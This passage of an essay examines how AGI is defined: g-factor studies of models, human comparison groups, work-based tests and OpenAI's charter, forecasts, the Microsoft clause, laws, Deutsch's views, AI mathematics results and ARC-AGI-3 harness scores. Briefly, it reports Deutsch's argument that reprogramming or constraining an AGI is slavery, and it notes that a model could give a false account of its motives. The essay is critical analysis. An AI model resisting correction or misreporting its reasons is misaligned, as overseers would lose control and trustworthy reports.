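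*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a 2025 preprint, asks whether applying CHC theory to language models is a category error, because psychologists validated the theory only on biological minds. This objection would be serious if the tests were meant to reveal hidden faculties inside the machine, but a performance definition can treat many of the tasks as worthwhile in themselves. A program that can tell you tomorrow what you said today does what the definition requires, even if its method is entirely different from a human's. The objection matters more when we use a few tasks to infer how a system would do on thousands of untested ones.

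In people, ability at one mental task usually predicts ability at others. Scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and a single statistical factor, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Somebody who passes a law exam can almost certainly follow a film and remember a colleague's name the next day, so employers don't need to check for these abilities.

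In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a common factor of this kind in language models, treating the models as the test-takers. One factor explains 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. That is far more than in humans, but scores can rise together without a shared ability behind them. In children aged 3 to 15, for example, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, which doesn't mean that tall people know more words. Krakauer points out that later models are better at nearly everything, and that developers train models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the tests they know about.

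The common factor also seems to have weakened. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. A second factor also appeared, which seems to separate deep reasoning from broad recall. The later group contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so these changes could easily be due to chance. If the common factor continues to weaken, a good result on one kind of test will predict results on others less well.

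Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that any model was an AGI, because correlation measures whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, not how well any of them do. Scores could correlate perfectly even if every model did badly on every test. Krakauer notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, whereas people who discuss AGI mostly care about the number of abilities. The five tests also cover little beyond knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, so they couldn't have revealed GPT-5's lack of long-term memory.

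### Which humans to compare with

A program can be better than most adults at drafting a contract and worse than most lawyers. Suppose we test an imaginary system on three tasks, each marked out of 100:

| Task | System | Median adult | Median person with the skill | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 60 | 20 | 70 | 95 |
| Solving a calculus problem | 80 | 10 | 75 | 100 |
| Recalling yesterday's conversation | 50 | 90 | 90 | 99 |

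If an AGI has to match humans on most tasks, this system qualifies against the median adult, whom it beats on two of the three tasks. It doesn't qualify against people with the relevant skills, whom it beats only at calculus, or against the best humans, who beat it at everything. If an AGI has to match humans on every task, the system fails against all three groups. Comparing a system with less skilled people makes the test easier for specialised skills, which most adults lack, but not for things that nearly everyone can do. A system with GPT-5's memory would therefore fail a test of all abilities even against the median adult.

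"All humanity" is an ambiguous standard. It could mean the best human at each task, which is close to Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level and describes no actual person. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a combination of everyone's knowledge and skills as too demanding for AGI. It could also mean a random sample of the world's population, which can be extremely easy to match. Most people can't write English well, so a chatbot that wrote mediocre English would still be above the median. Morris and colleagues therefore count only people who have the skill, but this makes rare skills harder to match, since the few people who have them have often trained for years.

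The median can also be more demanding than it sounds. If DeepMind's ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true proportion is higher, but it must be below half unless the same people are above the median in every faculty. Many ordinary adults would therefore fail to meet the standard in DeepMind's second type of profile. A 100% score on the Hendrycks definition is harder still, because it requires mastery of all ten abilities, and most college graduates would presumably fall short in at least one.

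Which of these groups is the right comparison depends on the purpose. If we want to know whether a program has the breadth of an ordinary mind, it makes sense to compare it with ordinary adults on things they do. If we want to know whether it could replace a radiologist, we should compare it with radiologists, because the median adult's ability to read an X-ray is irrelevant.

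## Defining the program by the work it can do

Several definitions of AGI are based on what a program can achieve in practice rather than on its profile of mental abilities. Similarly, an employer who wants X-rays read has little interest in that profile as long as the program reads them well. Some of these definitions use a single test, while OpenAI's well-known definition uses paid work in general.

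### Single tests

Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. People interpret it in many ways, so MIRI uses the rough conditions for a $100,000 prize that Hugh Loebner first offered in 1990. A program had to convince half the judges that it was human in a free 30-minute conversation, and to interpret sound and pictures. A narrow program might pass by specialising in imitation, for example by making spelling mistakes, complaining of tiredness and changing the subject whenever a question was hard. But a generally intelligent program might fail because it multiplied two long numbers instantly or truthfully said that it was a program.

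The coffee test, which Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012, requires a robot to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee and learning what the buttons do. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. Kitchens vary a lot, but a company could train a robot on thousands of them and on nothing else. MIRI's essay suggests that a researcher in the 1960s might similarly have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google's engineers made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. A program without a robot body fails the coffee test, however much else it can do.

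Goertzel's robot college student test is broader. A robot has to enrol at a human university, take classes the same way as other students and earn a degree. The difficulty depends on the degree. A system that had memorised the textbooks might pass a course with only written exams, but not one that included hospital placements. The test also excludes too much, since most adults have no degree but are still generally intelligent.

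Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to fully automate economically important jobs. He first wanted the programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, but then settled for the potential to automate them, because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy whip manufacturing did. MIRI prefer this test to the others and suggest making it precise with a list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.

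No human could pass every exam on a long list. MIRI replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. This reply works only if the examiners let the program train for each job. Otherwise, a program with a capable adult's general ability would fail most of the exams on its first day, while the Kludge AI could pass with one component for each job on the list.

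Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten very different tasks for their test, which makes it harder to pass with one trick. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing any cases. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Two systems could both pass while sharing only six successes, so we can't know from a pass exactly what a system can do. Three of the tasks call for a book worthy of a Pulitzer, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Nearly every human would fail the test, because reaching eight requires at least one of these three.

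A developer could also prepare for the ten published tasks, or use a different system for each. The AGI Society warns that a single system may not have all the abilities that several systems have between them. Its example is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and verified it, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

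### OpenAI's charter definition

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Each part of this definition is open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" excludes machines that need constant direction. A combine harvester outperforms people at harvesting, but a driver usually steers it. The phrase sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it is unclear whether a system could qualify if it worked for only an hour before needing help, or whether it would have to work for a month. Requiring complete independence would be too strict, because human employees also ask their managers questions. The plural "systems" is ambiguous too, since it might allow thousands of narrow programs to satisfy the definition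 together.

**"Outperform humans"** means that equalling them isn't enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but accepts work at human level. The charter doesn't specify which humans the program must outperform, or whether it must do so on quality, speed or cost. If a program translates slightly worse than a professional at a hundredth of the price, a shop may prefer it for instruction leaflets while a government rejects it for treaties. Human translators can also use the program themselves, so the standard it has to beat rises whenever it improves.

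**"Most economically valuable work"** presumably means more than half, but it isn't clear what we should count. Suppose a town has only three jobs:

| Job | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Share that is physical | Share the system does better than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 300 | $60 | 0% | 90% |
| Nursing | 300 | $40 | 60% | 30% |
| Cleaning | 400 | $20 | 100% | 0% |

Whether the system outperforms people at most work depends on the method:

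- If we count whole jobs, it can do none of the three.
- If we count hours, it does 360 out of 1,000 better, or 36%.
- If we weight those hours by wages, it does $19,800 worth out of $38,000, or 52%.
- If we count only hours of non-physical work, it does 360 out of 420, or 86%.

The system is therefore an AGI by only two of these four methods. Wages aren't a perfect measure of value either. A childminder is paid to look after a child, but a parent who does the same valuable work at home is not.

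The charter doesn't mention physical work, which earlier descriptions of AGI included. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This change makes sense if we want to define a program, because a robot's hands are not part of the program that controls them, though critics can fairly say that it moved the standard towards what machines can do easily.

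The definition must also specify whether to count the work people do today or the work they still do after AI has changed the economy. If the town's accountants hand over the 270 hours of work that the system does better, people are left with 730 hours, of which the system can do only 90 better, or 12%. By this count the system is further from AGI than before, although it is no less capable. We could avoid this by using the list of jobs from a particular date, but the list would become outdated. For example, most American workers in 1800 were farmers, and a set of self-steering farm machines that could do most of their work would hardly be an AGI.

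### Forecasts

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. The table compares five conditions, each of which people might loosely call AGI.

| What has to happen | Forecasters | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
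| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's "first general" AI | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two estimates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Sarma and colleagues report that both had moved earlier since the previous year's survey, by 13 years for every task and by 48 for full automation of labour. They say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey questions don't support this explanation, because both told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second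 date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap is therefore mainly evidence that researchers answer differently when they think about occupations instead of tasks.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, avoids the word "work" and lists tests that one unified system has to pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system must:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would have won Loebner's smaller, silver prize;
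- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The limit on SAT exams could exclude a very capable model simply because its training data contained old exams from the web.

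For the "first general" system, the conversation test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The estimate for this question is about four years later, perhaps largely because of the robot task. A system could meet either set of conditions without being able to hold down a job.

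The last estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its definition is stricter than OpenAI's because AI must succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just most work, and is compared with people near the top of each profession. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the institute's panel agree that it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047 on the same condition.

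Definitions can't explain all the differences in the table, because the forecasters were different people and answered up to three years apart. Sarma and colleagues add that people who work in the same organisations, look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions. But a date for AGI is hard to interpret unless we know exactly what has to happen by then.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

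For several years, a commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars depended on when AGI would arrive. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Willison explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had arrived.

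The charter definition was too vague to settle such a dispute, because a licence that ends with AGI needs a definite date. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that two people would probably disagree about the year it arrived, according to Scientific American.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it has little to do with generality. A narrow system that only chose advertisements might eventually earn $100 billion, while a generally intelligent system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Competition between companies with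 equally good systems would also reduce each company's profits. Because the reported threshold depended on the ability to generate profits, the companies could still have argued about whether a system that had not yet earned $100 billion was able to.

In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but its members still need a definition of AGI.

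The current terms date from April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) states that it has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. The agreement now relies on fixed dates and a cap on payments instead of a definition of AGI.

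### Statutes and bills

Lawmakers have written many definitions of AI but few of AGI. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly all existing and proposed legal definitions of AI to four families, none of which defines AGI. The closest is the European Union's "general-purpose AI", which covers models with many possible uses and doesn't require human-level ability.

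One US statute does use the term. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law Congress enacted in December 2025, created a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes the omission and describes AGI as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. The omission probably does little harm, because the committee only has to develop plans and write a report.

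*Senate Bill 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced to create a similar committee, defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This leaves out physical work but adds the word "potential", so a lawyer could argue that a mediocre system qualifies because further training might bring it up to human level.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal define "artificial superintelligence" in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The AI must have three characteristics, or people must be able to modify it easily so that it has them:

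- It can operate effectively on its own for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A system can meet the second condition by matching humans, so the bill's definition is closer to AGI with dangerous independence than to superintelligence in the usual sense. Developers' duties under the bill depend on the number of computing operations used in training, which an official can count without deciding whether the system is intelligent. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10²⁶ operations must take part in a government testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day.

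The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a more drastic proposal from September 3, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "A broad range" need not be a majority, so a system with serious weaknesses could qualify. Vagueness matters much more here than in the defence law because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

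President Trump made the terminology more confusing on September 29, 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in existing law. The legal definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so a spam filter could count as super intelligence. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, but only Congress can put it into law.

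### Whether work measures the program or the economy

Suppose two countries use identical copies of a medical program. One country lets it prescribe drugs, while the other requires a licensed doctor to write every prescription. The program does more paid work in the first country, but it is equally intelligent in both. Prices have a similar effect. If a robot costs $15 an hour to run, it can do a job more cheaply than a worker who earns $30 but not one who earns $5.

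Nilsson's emphasis on the potential to automate jobs keeps laws and slow adoption from affecting whether a program qualifies. AI Impacts also told its respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Prices can still matter after both changes, because if a definition requires machines to be cheaper than people, a rise in wages could make an unchanged program count as an AGI.

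Work has an important advantage as a source of tests, since customers and employers choose the tasks based on what they will pay for. A developer can't control those choices as easily as it can design a benchmark that suits its own model. Real jobs also include long projects with unclear instructions, which short tests tend to leave out.

A definition based on work must specify the tasks, how much each counts, which tools the program may use and how judges will assess the results. The economy can help us choose the tasks, but whether a program meets the definition would then depend on what it can do. If the definition omits these details, a claim that AGI has arrived is partly a claim about wages, prices and laws. An economist needs to know about these to predict unemployment, but they are not properties of the program.

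## The view that no test can define the program

Definitions based on work or test scores require a standard of success that can be stated in advance. David Deutsch, the physicist who argued from universality that AGI must be possible, denies that anyone can state one for AGI. He defines an AGI as a program that can create new explanations, and he thinks this ability makes it different in kind from every other program.

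An explanation accounts for why something happens. A tide table predicts high water, but the theory that the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea explains it. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) uses "thinking" to mean any process that can create this kind of understanding. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that thinkers do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Even imitation can require such guesses. A child who watches a man cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling has to guess that he wants to light a fire before she can copy him sensibly.

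This is a mechanism definition, but it doesn't describe most of the mechanism. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he proposes the rule in the paper's title and admits that nobody understands how creativity works. By that rule, nobody yet understands the ability his definition requires.

### The argument from specification

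Deutsch's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A programmer can specify an ordinary program by stating which outputs are acceptable. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, should turn 100 into 212.
2. Nobody can do this for new explanations. Suppose you want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, and you give the programmers a list of acceptable explanations. If the program later prints one of them, it hasn't created anything new, because you had to think of that explanation to write the list.
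3. No list of acceptable outputs can therefore define an AGI.
4. A fixed objective can't define one either, because an AGI must be able to choose its own problems and revise its objectives.

The dark matter example comes from the full version of his 2012 essay, *Creative blocks*. He put the point more briefly in *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO: "if you could specify it, you'd already have the answer".

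He is right that a list can't include an answer nobody has thought of, but most specifications aren't lists. An article in Communications of the ACM shows the difference with a number puzzle much like 2, 4, 6, 8. The listed values are only hints at the specification, which would be a rule such as "square the input" that determines the right output even for numbers nobody has tried.

A specification can even cover answers that nobody knows how to find. If a cryptographer asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a particular 600-digit number, a computer can check any proposed answer almost instantly, although the cryptographer may not know the answer. Similarly, a computer can verify a valid proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, however surprising the proof is. A program can therefore meet a specification by producing something new.

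Deutsch's better argument, which he shares with Popper, is that there is no criterion of truth, especially for explanations. Physics has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. A computer could check whether a theory of dark matter fits the astronomical data, but "dark matter is whatever produces these data" fits them perfectly and explains nothing. To reject it, the computer would have to recognise a good explanation, which requires much of the ability we are trying to define. Deutsch similarly objects that the Turing test needs a judge who can think.

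However, this only shows that we can't fully automate the test. People often rely on experts when no formula can settle a question. Physicists judge explanations of dark matter, for example, and the panel in the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have judged claims about AGI. Experts make mistakes and disagree, but their judgment can still serve as a test.

### Whether a fixed objective prevents thinking

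Deutsch's main example of a fixed objective is chess. Since Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, programmers have improved these programs by narrowing their search more and more to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that building an AGI will require giving up the method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

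He doesn't think we can test for this freedom directly. He imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and tests it at the end of term, so that a pupil who disobeys to pass the test is still obeying.

The argument works for a chess engine, whose objective leaves it nothing else to consider, but it is weaker when the objective is broad. A program with the fixed objective of finding important new mathematics would still have to choose problems, invent concepts and abandon projects that weren't working. Deutsch could reply that the program could never decide that mathematics was a waste of time. But that limits its motives rather than its understanding, and a person with an unshakeable obsession with mathematics can still be generally intelligent.

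A program's origin also doesn't determine what it can do. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy and study prime numbers. Deutsch considers whether programmers could evolve AGIs in a virtual environment, and he objects that success would involve vast suffering, not that it would be impossible. If selection can produce a mind that chooses its own objectives, he needs another reason to think that training can't.

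### Recognising an AGI without a test

We judge people's intelligence by their behaviour. You can tell that a new colleague is generally intelligent by talking to her and seeing what she does, without examining her brain or writing a specification for her. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, argue that in practice nobody can determine a function's properties from its behaviour. That may be so, but we have the same problem with the colleague, and we still judge her intelligent.

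Deutsch accepts some judgments from behaviour. He shares Turing's expectation that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", but says this partial ability to recognise success won't help anyone write the program. So people could apply his definition even though it doesn't provide a specification for the program.

Different people might judge the same behavior differently. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another animal do so. Patel thinks this looks like a guess followed by an experiment. Deutsch attributes it to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, like the one that lets a wolf run through a forest it has never seen. He does count telling a scary story around a campfire as creative, even though a story can be simpler than a hunt.

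Both the cat and the storyteller do something new, so Deutsch must be relying on a theory about what goes on inside them. He does the same with machines. When TNO's interviewer mentioned antibiotics that AI had discovered, Deutsch answered that the program probably matched chemical properties with properties of bacteria, which wasn't "really explanatory knowledge". He may be right in both cases, but as long as nobody knows how creativity works, a sceptic can say of any machine that somebody put the knowledge in beforehand, and an enthusiast can say the same of people. The definition excludes calculators and chess engines, but it may not settle whether the systems people argue about qualify. It would be useless in a contract, though it could help researchers decide what to study.

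### Deutsch's exchange with Sam Altman

On September 24, 2025, Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts how the host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting him live to Deutsch in Oxford.

Altman proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. The model would also be able to say how it found the solution, which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one, even if all of this "still just looked like a language model output". Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence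 starts with having your own story*.

Deutsch thereby conceded that a language model's outputs could persuade him, even though developers train such models towards testable objectives. Altman didn't claim that a correct theory would be enough. He also included the model's reasons for choosing the problem, which matter most to Deutsch. Deutsch said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning them into actions.

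Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it…* objects that such a model might not be good at much else. Deutsch can answer this objection with his belief that anything able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever anyone else can, given enough speed and memory. People who reject that belief would need to test the model on other subjects.

A language model could write a convincing account of its motives whether or not the account was true, because it learns from text that includes many scientists' accounts of their discoveries. Records of the model's work would be better evidence, especially if they showed that it had considered and rejected other problems before anyone mentioned quantum gravity.

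### New mathematics in 2026

AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, though they haven't solved quantum gravity. Many of the results concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists these problems on a website that AI developers now use as an informal benchmark.

Some early claims were wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found existing papers, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. That December, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought a language model had solved problem 333, but Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. They had more success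 in January with problem 728. GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof, another AI tool verified its logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

The most important result that experts have checked came in May 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε greater than 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be more than 0.014, as MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* reports. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the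 proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is much larger but much less certain. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, but a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.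 For now, the unit distance result is therefore better evidence than the whole collection.

Whether the unit distance proof counts against Deutsch depends on which of his claims we consider. He told TNO in 2022 that AI can't create something new, although it may find new implications of knowledge people put in. The proof is hard to reconcile with this. A defender could reply that it is only an implication of known mathematics, and MAA does emphasise that the model applied known approaches, but every human proof is an implication of axioms too. MAA also credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and working hard until it found a counterexample, which sounds a lot like Popper's guessing and criticising.

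Deutsch sometimes credits a machine's success to its maker. He told Patel that if a trading program makes a fortune, what's valuable is its inventor's idea about how to search for trades. That seems fair when the inventor supplied the decisive idea. But in the unit distance case, the crucial step was a sophisticated use of algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine credits the model with finding it.

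The results don't refute Deutsch's claim that an AGI must create explanations and choose its own problems. Erdős posed the unit distance problem and OpenAI selected the 4,000 questions, and whoever sets a problem can treat a valid proof as a fixed criterion of success. A proof can also be valid without explaining much. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but thought the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. On this reading, the models are like extremely good chess engines, and Deutsch never denied that such programs could outdo people.

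This defence of Deutsch also has limits. The unit distance proof did help mathematicians understand something, since four of them, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. And a model that works on the problems it is given might still be able to choose its own, as a doctoral student who accepts her supervisor's suggestion could have picked another topic. To test Deutsch's claim, researchers would have to let a model decide what to work on and see whether its choices were productive.

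### AGIs as people

Under Deutsch's definition, every AGI is a person. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School carried, he writes that a program that lacked even one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people wouldn't be an AGI. He thinks the ability to create explanations is what makes someone a person, and that it would be racist to deny a program personhood because it isn't made of carbon.

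Deutsch thinks the person would be the running program, not the computer, so taking away its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. He admits he can't say whether a billion copies of an AGI would each get a vote, or whether copies that are still executing identical steps are one person or many. He also thinks that reprogramming a running AGI would be a form of education, and that forcing an AGI to keep its thoughts within fixed limits would be slavery.

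These conclusions depend on the moral premise that the ability to create explanations is enough to give a being rights. Many people would say that the capacity to suffer matters more, and a program might explain dark matter without feeling anything. Deutsch is willing to use a word other than "person", but he would still give AGIs full human rights. If the unit distance proof counts as a new explanation, his view could imply that OpenAI owns a person. Anyone who finds that absurd can deny that the proof is the right kind of explanation, or accept Deutsch's definition of AGI but reject his claim about rights.

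## Which parts of a system count as the program

Deutsch thinks the person in an AGI would be the running program, not the computer, but that leaves open what belongs to the program. A commercial AI product contains a model, a harness and hardware, and may pass some work to other AI systems. We could attribute intelligence to the model alone, to the model with its harness, to the software and hardware together, or to the whole group of systems. Two people who share a definition of AGI can disagree about whether it exists because they draw this boundary in different places.

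### One model, two scores

The boundary drawn around the program can make a large difference to its test score. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players have to work out without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

On each turn of a game, the harness sends Astra the current grid, and Astra usually reasons privately before it replies with a move. With the Standard harness, that reasoning is gone by the next turn, and Astra has only the notes it chose to write in its visible replies. These notes were very compact. One of them, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded part of a plan for moving two mechanisms.

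The Provider Adapter passes the private reasoning on from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which means that it summarises the earlier part of a conversation when the whole has become too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
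| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different settings because each is the best result for its harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between their scores is smallest at "max" and largest at "low". Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000, presumably because Astra didn't have to work out the game again on each turn.

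Much of the gap may come from how the harness handles the history of the game rather than from preserving the reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% without it. ARC Prize gives scores only for the two features together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Astra also did worse on the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

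### Which score to compare

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each company supplied its own harness, we wouldn't know whether the winner had a better model or better software around it. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to give all test-takers the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategies. It leaves tools such as code execution off unless the published settings specify otherwise. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

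Comparing scores across the two harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The improvement is still large, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

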